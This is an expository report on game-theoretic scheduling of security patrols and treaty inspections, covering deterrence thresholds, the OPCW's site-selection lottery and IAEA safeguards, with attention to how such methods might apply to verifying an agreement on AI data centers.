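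The officers could also ask for a new location if they thought the current one was a waste of time. They did so on eight of the ten days that used equal-odds schedules and never on days that used TRUSTS. Delle Fave and colleagues argue that this put TRUSTS at a disadvantage, because the officers' judgment improved the equal-odds schedules. They may be right, but moving to a better location also takes time.

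The differences were statistically significant, but the test treated each half hour as independent, even though the same two officers worked every half hour of a given day. With only 21 days of data, the test probably understates the uncertainty. The trial also did not include a comparison with officers who stood at the busiest stations, who might have caught just as many people for a few weeks, until riders learned where the officers were.

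Most importantly for deterrence, the trial was too short for riders to learn the odds and change their behavior, as Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge. A Stackelberg schedule is supposed to work by influencing people who have observed it, but the trial tested only whether the schedules found offenders. The researchers proposed a controlled trial of about a year to test this effect, but noted that police departments are reluctant to run long experiments that interfere with daily security.

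### Attackers who make mistakes

ARMOR and IRIS assume that the attacker always picks the best target. PROTECT instead uses quantal response, a model in which attackers choose better options more often but not always. The probability that the attacker chooses site i is

qᵢ = e^(λUᵢ) / (the sum of e^(λUⱼ) over all sites j),

where Uᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff at site i, e is about 2.718, and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the better option. If λ is zero, the attacker chooses at random. As λ grows, the attacker approaches the perfect opponent of the standard model.

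In the earlier three-site example, equal inspection odds gave the cheater expected payoffs of 3.33 at A, 0.67 at B and −0.67 at C. For these payoffs, quantal response predicts the following choices.

| λ | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 71.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |
| 1.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The value of λ only has meaning relative to the scale of the payoffs. If an analyst doubled every payoff, λ would have to be half as large to describe the same behavior.

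The evidence for quantal response comes from laboratory experiments in which people play the attacker. An and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which quantal response predicted people's choices in security games better than competing models. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ARMOR's scheduling method performed very well against human players, although a better method might have exploited the players' predictable mistakes. But laboratory players risk very little and don't have months to plan or specialists to consult.

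Nobody could estimate λ for PROTECT from real attacks. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with a λ of 0.5 would behave almost randomly, and one with a λ of 4 would nearly always choose the best target. Coast Guard experts suggested considering a broad range, so An and colleagues chose 1.5, the assumed value that gave the defender the best average result against attackers with a λ between 0.5 and 4.

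The new model changed which schedule was best. Against a perfect attacker, the best schedule usually leaves several targets equally attractive, as in the ORIGAMI procedure. If a crew then misses some patrols, at least one of those targets is likely to get less coverage than planned, and a perfect attacker will find it. PROTECT's schedules typically have only one weakest target, so errors elsewhere do less harm. In simulations where coverage could differ from the plan by up to 10 or 20 percentage points, PROTECT's schedules did better than those designed for a perfect attacker at every value of λ tested, from 0 to 6.

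Despite this robustness, a schedule designed for a fallible attacker may offer a weaker guarantee in the worst case. PROTECT treats the attacker's gain as the Coast Guard's loss, and in such a game a schedule designed for a perfect attacker offers the best worst-case guarantee, provided that crews carry it out exactly.

### Savings and audits

The largest published estimates of the benefits of security games come from CREATE, a homeland security research center at the University of Southern California. *Centers of Excellence Landscape III* (von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues, 2022) gives median net benefits of about $530 million for IRIS, $36 million for PROTECT and $29 million for ARMOR. Security games are sometimes credited with saving more than $100 million, though the origin of that figure is unclear. The CREATE estimates exceed it only if IRIS is included, since the other two total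 $65 million. The PROTECT figure is an estimate of reduced vulnerability to attack, not of money the Coast Guard saved.

The ARMOR estimate is the easiest to check. Maya (2019), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, estimates the benefit at $3.18 million a year. About 95 percent of that comes from the airport needing two police teams instead of four, but Maya offers no staffing records to show that the airport made this cut. If it kept all four teams, it saved almost no money, though it may have gained security.

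These estimates are not independent, because CREATE had funded work on both ARMOR and PROTECT, and its analysts worked at the same university as the developers. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues report, however, that peer reviewers viewed the analyses favorably.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed the air marshals several times. It examined their whole deployment strategy, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of scheduling software. In January 2009, nine months before the air marshals began using IRIS, GAO reported that an independent assessment had found their approach reasonable. In 2016, GAO found that the service based its deployments only partly on assessed risk. It recommended giving risk more weight when dividing marshals between international and domestic flights, and documenting why the service chose particular foreign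 destinations. A program that assigns marshals to a given set of flights can't correct a poor decision about how many marshals those flights should get.

The 2016 audit also raised doubts about the risk estimates. A former air marshal writing in the trade publication HSToday quoted its finding that the service had relied on the "intuitive, qualitative perceptions" of 30 experts. If similar judgments supplied the payoffs for IRIS, the accuracy of those judgments limited the quality of its schedules.

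By August 2024, the air marshals and the TSA had largely carried out 20 recommendations that GAO had made since 2016. But the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security said the agency still had no baseline goals for measuring how effective the marshals' daily operations were (Government Executive, 2024). Without such goals, outsiders have little basis for judging whether any scheduling method works.

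It is unclear which systems are still in use. According to Maya, ARMOR was upgraded in 2014 and ran until 2017. An and Tambe list Boston, New York, Los Angeles and several other ports as users of PROTECT. HSToday reports that the air marshals revised their deployment strategy in March 2018 to cover more high-risk missions, which they typically learn of 72 hours in advance. This may have changed what they needed from a program like IRIS.

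### Why deterrence is so hard to measure

Suppose terrorists would try to attack a port once every 20 years on average, and a new schedule halves that rate. The chance of ten years without an attempt is then 78 percent with the new schedule and 61 percent without it. Ten years without an attempt would therefore be very weak evidence that the schedule worked.

Experiments are difficult too. Jain and colleagues decided against an experiment that would have alternated between old and new schedules at the airport for several months, partly because an attacker who watched both would respond to the mixture. In their view, perhaps the most conclusive evidence of the programs' merits was that the police kept using them. This suggests that the schedules were practical and that officers trusted them, but an agency can be satisfied with a system that has no effect on terrorists.

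Treaty inspectors would face the same difficulty, because serious violations should be rare and a year without a detected one could mean either that the state complied or that it cheated successfully. Fare evasion is much easier to study because it happens constantly and involves thousands of people, which also makes the 63 percent improvement on the Blue Line a poor guide to how a government would respond to inspections of its data centers.

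The practical findings should transfer better. An inspectorate could search its own past visits for patterns like the ones in Los Angeles and Boston without knowing the state's payoffs. It could also hire specialists in AI hardware to plan mock violations around a draft schedule. And it could rate sites by attributes such as chip count and power supply, as the air marshals did with flights. The parties to a treaty might dispute these ratings, though, whereas an airport's police can settle theirs among themselves.

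Inspectors would also need plans for interrupted trips. TRUSTS treats delays on the metro as accidents, but a state that wanted to protect a site could delay inspectors on purpose, by holding up a visa or disputing access at the gate, and it would do so when they were most likely to find something.

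## How many inspections are enough to deter cheating?

The number of treaty inspections matters mainly because it affects whether a state decides to cheat. An inspection can reveal a violation but usually can't prevent it, so finding one means the agreement has failed to restrain the state. Airport police, by contrast, do well when an attacker runs into one of their patrols, because the patrol can stop the attack.

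Complying is still worth 0 to the cheater, but the inspector now prefers lawful behavior to a detected violation, and a detected violation to an undetected one. Under this assumption, which von Stengel credits to Maschler, both sides want to avoid a violation that inspectors find.

### Announcing the odds

Suppose a state has one site, where it would gain 10 from an undetected violation and lose 10 from a detected one. The inspector loses 1 by making a visit, 10 if a violation goes undetected, and 3 plus the 1 for the visit if a violation is detected.

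| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | Inspector −1, state 0 | Inspector −4, state −10 |
| Inspector stays home | Inspector 0, state 0 | Inspector −10, state 10 |

If neither side can see the other's choice, no pair of fixed choices is stable. An inspector who was sure the state would comply would skip the visit to save its cost, and a state that was sure no inspector would come would violate. In the Nash equilibrium, both sides act at random. The inspector visits half the time, so violating is worth 0 to the state, the same as complying. The state violates one time in seven, so the inspector's average loss is about 1.43 whether or not it visits.

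Under inspector leadership, the inspector can commit to a 51 percent chance of visiting, just enough to break the state's tie between violating and complying. Violating then has an expected payoff of −0.2 for the state, so it always complies. The inspector's average loss is 0.51, all of it from visits. Violations fall from one period in seven to none, with almost the same number of visits.

Von Stengel proves that this happens in any two-by-two inspection game with the same general structure. The inspector, as leader, announces the same odds it would use in the Nash equilibrium. The state's expected payoff stays the same, but the inspector does better because the state stops violating.

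The announcement works because it binds the inspector to keep paying for visits that are expected to find nothing. Without that commitment, an inspector who expects compliance has a reason to skip the visit, and a state that knows this has a reason to cheat now and then.

Commitment also changes the effect of a larger penalty. Suppose the penalty for a detected violation rises from 10 to 30. In the Nash equilibrium, the inspector halves its inspection rate to 25 percent, but the state still violates one time in seven. The violation rate doesn't change because it depends only on the inspector's payoffs. Under inspector leadership, the inspector can make the same cut, and the state complies fully.

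An inspector that gains nothing by skipping visits has less need for an announcement. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) leaves the cost of inspections out of the inspector's payoff because member states fix the budget of a body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the example above, if the inspector gains nothing by skipping a visit, the state complies even without an announcement, because the inspector would visit every time if the state were at all likely to violate. A budget that can be spent only on inspections can therefore partly replace a public commitment, but less so if the inspectorate can assign the same staff to other work it prefers.

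Announcing the odds of inspection may not be enough to deter cheating if the state can count visits and the inspector can run out of them. In the earlier game with two periods and one inspection, the inspector visits in the first period with probability one third. If the inspector commits to these odds, the state complies in the first period. If the visit takes place then, the state violates in the second period without risk of detection. If the inspector loses half as much from a detected violation as from an undetected one, commitment reduces its average loss from 0.67 to 0.33.

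Under an annual quota of visits, a state could cheat safely once the inspectorate had used up the quota. Von Stengel mentions a possible extension of the model in which the treaty instead fixes an overall frequency of inspections and a public method of drawing lots. The risk of inspection would then be the same in each period, however many visits had already taken place.

### The deterrence threshold

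With several sites, the inspector has to make cheating unattractive at every one of them. Let g again be the state's gain from an undetected violation at a site, and let P be the penalty for a detected one. If a visit always finds a violation, the earlier formula for coverage shows that lowering the state's expected payoff there to 0 or less takes

c ≥ g / (g + P).

The deterrence threshold is the sum of these coverage probabilities over all the sites. In the three-site example, the penalty is 10 everywhere.

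| Site | Gain | Coverage needed if a visit always finds a violation | Coverage needed if a visit finds it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| B | 6 | 0.375 | 0.750 |
| C | 4 | 0.286 | 0.571 |
| Total visits per period | | 1.161 | 2.321 |

If visits always find violations, the inspector could schedule the visits it needs by drawing one of 56 equally likely tickets each period: 9 for a visit to both A and B, 19 for A alone, 12 for B alone and 16 for C alone. The state must not learn in advance which periods have two visits. Otherwise, it could wait for a period with only one, when the chance of a visit to A is 19 in 47, and expect to gain about 1.9 by violating at A. An inspectorate that brought in extra staff only for periods with two visits might accidentally reveal which periods those are.

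Deterrence sets in abruptly at a threshold. In the three-site example, one visit per period does not deter the state, but adding one more visit about every six periods does. A state that made mistakes, like the attackers in the Coast Guard's model, would respond more gradually. Even so, an inspectorate just below the threshold would get much more from a small budget increase than one far below it.

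Avenhaus and Krieger call an inspection system effective if lawful behavior is the state's equilibrium strategy, and efficient if it achieves this at the lowest cost. Under this definition, a system can't be 80 percent effective against a given state, though it can cost more than necessary.

The formula also shows that larger penalties reduce the number of inspections needed. With forty similar sites and ten visits a month, coverage is 0.25 at every site, which deters cheating only if the penalty is at least three times the gain. If the penalty equals the gain, the inspectorate needs twenty visits a month.

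The penalty for cheating includes any benefits that the state would lose if inspectors caught it, such as access to imported chips, but not benefits it would keep. In the three-site example, if membership in the agreement is worth 2 per period and the state loses it only if caught cheating, the effective penalty is 12 and the threshold falls to 1.04 visits.

### Visits that miss violations

Let d be the chance that a visit finds a violation that is there. The chance of detection at a site is then c × d, so the inspector needs

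c ≥ g / (d × (g + P)).

If d is one half, the three-site example takes 2.32 visits per period, twice as many as before. Raising d to 0.75 would cut the requirement to 1.55 visits, so better instruments or longer stays may be cheaper than more trips.

Better visits may even be essential. At site A, a d of 0.5 already requires a visit in every period. If d were 0.4, the formula would require a coverage probability of 1.25, which is impossible. Even with a visit in every period, the state would expect to gain 2 by violating at A. The inspector would need either a second independent check in the same period, which would raise the chance of detection to 0.64, or a larger penalty.

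Inspections that depend on measurements can also raise false alarms, which harm both sides. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) look for simple rules that account for false alarms.

### Finding violations in time

The threshold so far treats a violation as either found or missed, but for many treaties the time until detection also matters. Avenhaus and Krieger analyze a facility with a full inventory at the end of each year, which always finds a violation, and one extra inspection at the end of the first, second or third quarter. The state gains a fixed amount for each quarter that a violation goes undetected and incurs a penalty when inspectors find it.

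If the extra inspection never misses a violation, the inspector does best to schedule it randomly, at the end of the first quarter with probability 1/3, the second with 1/2 and the third with 1/6. The state can begin cheating at the start of the year or just after any of these dates, and its best starting times all give it an average of 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months, before detection. It complies if the penalty is larger than what it would gain in that time.

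If the extra inspection misses half of all violations, the average time to detection rises to 2.67 quarters, or eight months, so the required penalty rises by 45 percent. The increases are limited because the annual inventory still catches every violation.

When the penalty is larger than deterrence requires, many lotteries deter the state. Avenhaus and Krieger credit the mathematician Marc Kilgour with naming this set of lotteries the "cone of deterrence". The lottery that is best against a determined cheater is always in this set, so an inspector can use it without knowing whether the penalty is large enough to deter. This is useful because nobody can measure a state's gains and penalties precisely.

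Avenhaus and Krieger also apply the model to storage sites for spent nuclear fuel, where inspectors check the seals on heavy casks. Each cask contains enough plutonium for a possible weapon, so the inspectors want to detect even one broken seal. If they check 50 of 100 seals at random, they find a single broken seal half the time. If the average time to detection must be no more than six months, the inspectorate has three options.

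| Extra inspections per year | Seals checked at each | Seals checked in total | Working time at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84 | 7 hours |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 46 | 138 | 3 hours 50 minutes |

A single thorough inspection takes the least work and travel. But inspectors may have only two to three hours a day inside the storage area, so checking 84 seals would take three or four days, and the cost of hotels could make a single inspection no longer the best choice.

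Unlike in this example, much of the gain from a prohibited AI training run may come when training finishes, so an inspection that finds the violation a week later may achieve little. *Timely inspection and deterrence* covers a closer case, in which inspectors must detect a violation within a critical time to meet the agreement's objectives. If a training run takes three months, an inspectorate would have to calculate its coverage probabilities over periods shorter than that, however many visits it made in a year.

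### Concentrating effort or spreading it

A detection function gives the chance of finding a violation for each level of inspection effort at a site. Its shape determines whether inspectors should make a few thorough visits or many brief ones. In *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004) study an inspector who divides a fixed amount of staff, equipment or time between two independent parties, and ask how much the inspector needs to deter both. Kilgour and Avenhaus (1994) had already examined the IAEA's version of this problem in *The optimal distribution of IAEA inspection effort*, written for Canada's foreign ministry.

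If each additional hour of inspection adds more to the chance of detection than the last (a convex detection function), the inspector should concentrate on one party chosen at random. If each additional hour adds less (a concave function), the inspector should divide its effort among the parties in a fixed way.

Suppose there are two identical sites and one unit of effort, and let x be the effort spent at a site. The table shows the chance of detecting a violation at either site.

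| Detection function | Half the effort at each site | All the effort at one site, chosen by coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| x² (convex) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| √x (concave) | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The probability of detecting a violation could be a convex function of inspection time if inspectors had to match two records, each from a different set, to find it. If they have time to read only half of each set, chosen at random, they find both records a quarter of the time. The function is likely to be concave when the first hours reveal the obvious problems and later hours mostly repeat the same checks.

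Choosing the wrong approach can waste a lot of effort. Suppose the gain and the penalty are equal, so deterrence requires a detection probability of 0.5 at each site. Concentrating effort takes one unit under either function, while splitting it takes 1.41 units with the convex function and 0.5 with the concave one.

Many real visits probably combine the two shapes, because a team has to travel and get into the site before it can find anything. Suppose this takes two days, and each working day afterward gives the team a 50 percent chance of finding a still-undetected violation. A visit with one working day then yields a detection probability of 0.167 per day of staff time, compared with 0.188 for two working days and 0.175 for three. Sending teams for two working days each, to sites chosen by lottery, therefore achieves a given level of deterrence with the least staff time.

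Avenhaus and Kilgour conclude that limits set in advance on how an inspector distributes its effort can be very wasteful. For example, a rule requiring equal effort for every party every year would force the inspector to split its effort even when the detection function was convex, which would halve the chance of detection in the x² example. Giving every party equal odds of receiving the full effort would be just as fair and would avoid this loss.

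Inspectors rarely have a formula for the detection function at a real facility. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization*, Ward and Schneider (2016) use simulation to estimate detection at a gas centrifuge enrichment plant, which spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope used in reactors and bombs. Their model pairs inspection methods based on IAEA practice with ways a state could divert material or misuse the plant. The simulation calculates the chance of detection for each pair, and the payoff depends on both that chance and the quantity and quality of the material the state would obtain. They then find a Nash equilibrium through fictitious play, in which each side repeatedly chooses its best reply to what the other has done so far.

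A budget limits the inspector's choices. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Safeguards Selection and Optimization*, Ward describes a version that also includes a plant for reprocessing spent fuel. Ward notes that the IAEA's verification budget rose only from about $145 million in 2007 to $160 million in 2010, barely faster than inflation. When inspectors check a plant's material balance, the program can allocate money to more frequent inspections or to larger teams. It can also calculate the most that a new monitoring technology would be worth, which could help decide what equipment to install in data centers.

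However, the costs in Ward's version are invented and not in dollars. Two inspectors cost twice as much as one. The model also assumes that the state is trying to cheat, so it shows how best to use a budget but not how large a budget would make the state comply. To find that, an inspectorate would have to compare the resulting chance of detection with g/(g + P), using its own estimates of the state's gains and penalties.

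### When more resources leave the inspector worse off

More inspections can hurt the inspector if neither side commits first. In *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (2013), Deutsch, Golany and colleagues study a game in which an inspector divides a budget among several sites and a cheater decides where to violate, if anywhere, without seeing the division. Their threshold for full compliance is the same as the one above, with effort in place of coverage.

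One of their examples has seven sites, where a violation is worth 30, 25, 20, 18, 12, 10 and 7 to the cheater. Each unit of effort at a site lowers the cheater's payoff there by 1, so deterring every violation takes a budget of 122 units, the sum of these values. With a budget of 5 or less, the inspector spends everything at the first site and the cheater always violates there. Each unit saves the inspector 10, so a budget of 5 saves 50.

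At that point, the first two sites are equally attractive to the cheater. With a slightly larger budget, the cheater violates one time in three at the second site, where the inspector allocates almost nothing, and the inspector's savings drop to about 33. They don't return to 50 until the budget reaches 7.5, so an inspector with a budget of 5 would turn down an increase to 6 or 7. Deutsch and colleagues compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow traffic because each driver chooses a route selfishly.

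The drop happens because, in a Nash equilibrium, the inspector must be willing to divide its effort between the two sites. A unit of effort saves twice as much at the second site if a violation happens there, so the inspector is willing to divide its effort only if the cheater goes there half as often as to the first. The inspector has no way in this game to steer the cheater back.

An inspector who commits to a plan first avoids the problem, because it can always announce a plan that leaves the extra resources unused. It can usually do better. With a budget of 7, the inspector can commit 6 units to the first site and 1 to the second, which makes a violation worth 24 to the cheater at either site. If the cheater breaks the tie in the inspector's favor, it violates at the first site and the inspector saves 60, compared with 46.7 in the Nash equilibrium.

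The paradox also depends on how much harm an uninspected violation would do at each site. The savings leave this out because they measure only the harm that inspections prevent. If violations do equal harm everywhere, the inspector is worse off with a budget of 6 than with 5. But if a violation at the second site does much less harm than one at the first, the inspector may gain overall when the cheater moves there.

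Deutsch and colleagues get a result more worrying for a treaty when they repeat the example with limits on the effort the inspector may spend at two of the sites. A violation at the fourth site is worth 18 and the limit there is 8, so the cheater can always get 10 from violating there. No budget is then enough to make the cheater comply, and the inspector can use only 55 of the 122 units that would have deterred every violation without the limits. A state that negotiated tight limits on access to just one important data center could likewise undermine deterrence, even if it allowed unlimited visits everywhere else.

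### Dividing inspections among states

A treaty inspectorate usually has to deter several states. In *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, Avenhaus and Canty (2011) look for a rational way to divide inspections among states, with deterrence as the main condition. They note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as originally conceived, stressed objectivity. A natural way to be objective is to set the same detection probability for every state.

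Inspecting all sites with equal odds can waste visits when states have different incentives. Suppose that two states have one site each. The first would gain 10 from an undetected violation and lose 10 from a detected one, so it needs coverage of 0.5. The second would gain 2 and lose 18, so it needs only 0.1. An average of 0.6 visits per period is therefore enough to deter both if each site gets the coverage it needs. If those visits are split equally, each site gets coverage of 0.3, and the first state expects to gain 4 by cheating. Deterring both with equal odds takes one visit per period.

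Avenhaus and Krieger recount that when IAEA administrators tried to set one target detection probability for several states, the American statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem". Choosing a detection probability for a single state amounts to making an assumption about its gains from cheating and its penalties if caught. Those are political judgments, and one technical target can't replace them when states have different incentives.

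Dividing inspections among states also differs from dividing them among one state's sites. Suppose sites A, B and C from the earlier example belong to three states that decide separately, and the inspector has one visit per period. The coverage that was best against a single state leaves an expected gain of 0.87 at every site, so all three states would violate. The inspector should instead give A a coverage of 0.5 and B 0.375, which deters both, and use the remaining 0.125 at C, where the third state would expect to gain 2.25 and would violate. This allocation would be a mistake against a single state, because that state would violate at C.

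Dividing inspections well takes more calculation when there are more states and more facilities in each. *An inspection game with multiple inspectees* (2007) extends the two-party model to any number of countries, each pursuing its own national interest, and gives a method for assigning staff to individual facilities. But if the budget is below the threshold, the inspectorate still has to choose which state to leave undeterred. Under inspector leadership, the published odds would also reveal that choice to everyone.

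## How do treaty inspectorates choose sites now?

Treaty inspectorates have more sites than they can visit, and they allocate their visits by rules that governments have negotiated. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention in 193 member states, comes closest to a security game. It picks most of the factories it visits by a weighted lottery and has published the formula. Nuclear inspectors plan their visits state by state, and the last US-Russian arms treaty gave each side a fixed number of inspections a year.

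### The factories in the lottery

The convention bans chemical weapons but lets industry make chemicals with peaceful uses. Three schedules list the chemicals of most concern, starting with those that have few peaceful uses. The OPCW may also inspect "other chemical production facilities", which make organic chemicals that are not on the schedules, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons. The OPCW (2025) gives these figures for 2024:

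| Type of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspections | Share inspected | Inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Other production | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |

A security game would also give more coverage to the more dangerous sites. But a site in the last group in the table can expect a visit only about once in 32 years, and a five-year violation there would have roughly a one in seven chance of coinciding with an inspection. Under the deterrence formula, if a visit always finds a violation, annual coverage of 3.1 percent deters a state only if the penalty is at least 31 times the gain. If a visit finds it half the time, the penalty must be 64 times the gain. Inspectors took and analyzed samples in only six of the 200 industry inspections that year, so the lower detection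 rate may be more realistic.

A government caught making chemical weapons could well face a penalty that large, and defectors or foreign intelligence agencies might expose it without any inspection. But routine visits to this group probably add little to the deterrent.

### How the lottery works

The OPCW has used the current method for these 4,441 sites since January 2012. Its first step, as the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) explains, is to give each site a relevance score named A15:

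A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Plants at the site that make unscheduled organic chemicals | The number of plants |
| M | Yearly production | 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, otherwise 1 |
| G | Type of product | 1, 3 or 7, with 7 for groups that include pesticides and pharmaceuticals |
| P | Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 7 if any plant makes them, otherwise 1 |
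| A | Time since the last inspection | Years since the visit divided by 10, up to a maximum of 1 |

A site with one medium-sized plant that makes a phosphorus-based pesticide scores 3 × 7 × 7 = 147. Four very large plants making basic chemicals without phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine score only 8. The largest plants get a low M, presumably because a plant built to produce one chemical in bulk is hard to convert.

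The OPCW then ranks each state's uninspected sites by score. The top third goes into Pool A, the middle third into Pool B and the bottom third into Pool C. Each pool combines sites from all states, and Pool D holds the sites that inspectors have already visited. The OPCW reserves some visits for Pool D and gives 85 percent of the rest to Pool A, 10 percent to Pool B and 5 percent to Pool C. In the 2015 draw, 34 of 169 visits went to Pool D, which left 135 first visits, about 115 of them for Pool A (Gulay and Forman, 2015, *Data Analytics and the CWC*).

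Within a pool, a state with n sites gets 1 + ½√n geographical points. It also gets technical points, which follow the same formula with the sum of its sites' scores in place of n. A state's chance on each draw is the average of its share of all the geographical points and its share of all the technical points. Its sites split the geographical part of this chance equally and the technical part in proportion to their scores.

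The square roots favor sites in states with few sites. Suppose a pool contains 100 sites in one state and four in another, and every site scores 100. The larger state has 96 percent of the sites but only a 79 percent chance of being selected on each draw, so a site in the smaller state is almost seven times as likely to be drawn as one in the larger state. If the gains and penalties were the same everywhere, a security game would give all 104 sites equal odds. The OPCW's formula needs about 22 percent more visits than equal odds would to give the larger state's sites the same coverage.

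Splitting visits equally among a state's sites also has a drawback. For example, a state might have ten sites where a violation is worth 10 and ten where it is worth 1, with a penalty of 100 at every site and scores proportional to the gains. If all twenty sites are in one pool, the number of visits needed to deter the state depends on the rule for allocating them.

| Rule | Visits needed per year |
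|---|---|
| Best odds | 1.01 |
| OPCW formula | 1.29 |
| Equal odds | 1.82 |

The formula achieves about two thirds of the savings the inspectorate could get by abandoning equal odds. Three separate pools would improve targeting within this state, but they cause problems between states.

### What the OPCW's own reviews found

The OPCW reviews the method every year, and its *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) covers the plan for 2022. The budget had shrunk to 110 inspections of these sites, but the review analyzes a full draw of 162 to allow comparison with the year before. Sites with a score of at least 100, which the OPCW treats as highly relevant, made up 22 percent of all the sites and received 40 percent of the planned inspections. A highly relevant site was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to be chosen as one with a lower score. When the OPCW introduced the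 method, it forecast that 54 percent of inspections would go to highly relevant sites.

Nearly all of the targeting comes from dividing sites into pools. The OPCW found that within a pool, a site's score makes little or no difference to its chance of selection. In Pool A, the least relevant sites were the most likely to be selected.

| Score | Share of sites in Pool A | Share of planned inspections from Pool A |
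|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 to 99 | 49% | 33% |
| 100 or more | 37% | 42% |

A Pool A site with a score below 10 was about 1.6 times as likely to receive a visit as one with a score of 100 or more. The 2021 draw shows the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It probably arises because the OPCW ranks sites within each state. A state with only low-scoring factories still puts its highest-scoring third into Pool A, and if it has few such sites, the square roots raise their odds of a visit.

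The OPCW adjusted the method in 2019, after the number of states receiving these inspections had fallen for several years. The number of states due for inspection rose to 46 in the 2020 plan. Some states had also complained about sites being drawn again soon after a visit, and the changes made this less likely. In the 2022 plan, only 16 of the 162 inspections were repeat visits.

The OPCW's practice departs furthest from a security game in how it treats recently inspected sites. A visit this year does not prevent a violation next year, so a recently inspected site should keep roughly the same odds of inspection. Under the OPCW's rules, it becomes one of the safest places to cheat, because the A factor cuts its score by 90 percent in the following year and it competes for a small reserve of visits.

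A reasonable argument for visiting new sites first is that inspectors learn more there. After 108 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, they recommended that the state add information to its declarations, and three sites turned out not to be open to inspection because of errors in the declarations. But by the 2023 review, three quarters of the states had almost no uninspected sites left, and the OPCW expected that within a few years only four or five would still have many.

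The OPCW's method for selecting sites is officially still an interim measure, as the OPCW was already describing it in 2007. Under the convention, proposals by member states should also influence the choice of sites, but governments have never agreed on how. States discussed the method's performance again in 2024, and the OPCW announced no replacement in its report on that year.

### The cap on visits to one state

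The convention limits how many inspections a state must accept each year at its Schedule 3 and other production sites combined. The maximum is three plus 5 percent of the number of such sites it has declared, or 20, whichever is lower. No site may be inspected more than twice a year.

| Sites declared by the state | Most inspections per year | Highest average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% |
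| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

When the lottery selects more sites in a state than the cap allows, the OPCW gives the extra visits to other states in the order of the draw. This happened in the 2022 plan. The correlation between a state's number of sites and the number selected fell from 0.98 to 0.89 when the cap took effect.

In a security game, moving a visit away from a state that is still below its deterrence threshold makes sense only if the visit would deter another state. The OPCW moves it because its rules cap the number of visits each state can receive in a year. The cap also gives states useful information, because a government that has received its last permitted visit knows that no further routine inspection of these sites can come before January. Another member could still request a challenge inspection, but none did in 2024.

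The cap on visits per state will matter more as uninspected sites become concentrated in a few countries. Five states can receive at most 100 visits a year in total, including visits to Schedule 3 sites, so the OPCW will have to spend more of its budget on repeat visits, whatever its priorities are.

### Bargaining over the total

Governments also decide how many inspections there are. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, then 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021 during the pandemic. The number recovered to 200 in 2024 and, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), stayed there in 2025, with 210 planned for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The director-general warned in March 2026 that the year's plan might not be feasible because of worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries.

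India (2025) called 241 a return to the previous level rather than an increase, and argued in a separate statement that the OPCW could afford it without nominal budget growth. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) also supports restoring the number. Neither side seems to have derived its figure from what would deter a violation. If the OPCW divided 241 inspections as it did in 2015, the other production sites would get 169, or 3.8 percent coverage. The penalty needed for deterrence would fall from 31 to about 25 times the gain from a violation, which helps only if some state faces a penalty between those two multiples.

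To save money, the OPCW combines inspections into one trip where it can. It made 54 such trips in 2024, 42 of which each stayed within one country. Combined trips can make the second visit easier to predict, since a government that has just received a team knows the same inspectors may soon inspect another of its factories.

### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA inspects much more intensively. In recent years it has made around 3,000 inspections and other verification visits a year at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and its regular budget has provided over €150 million a year for verification. That averages about two visits per location per year, although inspectors spread them very unevenly.

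For decades the IAEA decided how often to inspect a facility mainly by the type and quantity of nuclear material there. Inspectors had to check separated plutonium, which a state could quickly turn into a weapon, about once a month, and low-enriched uranium about once a year. The agency treated states with identical facilities almost identically, so it devoted a great deal of effort to countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as Japan, Canada and Germany, whether or not anyone suspected them of wanting a bomb.

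The IAEA now writes a plan for each state as a whole. Its analysts work out the routes by which that state could obtain material for a weapon, and they direct inspections at the steps that matter most. This is much closer to a security game, because the value of visiting one facility depends on what the state could do at its others. However, the agency does not publish inspection odds or calculate them from estimates of the state's gains and penalties.

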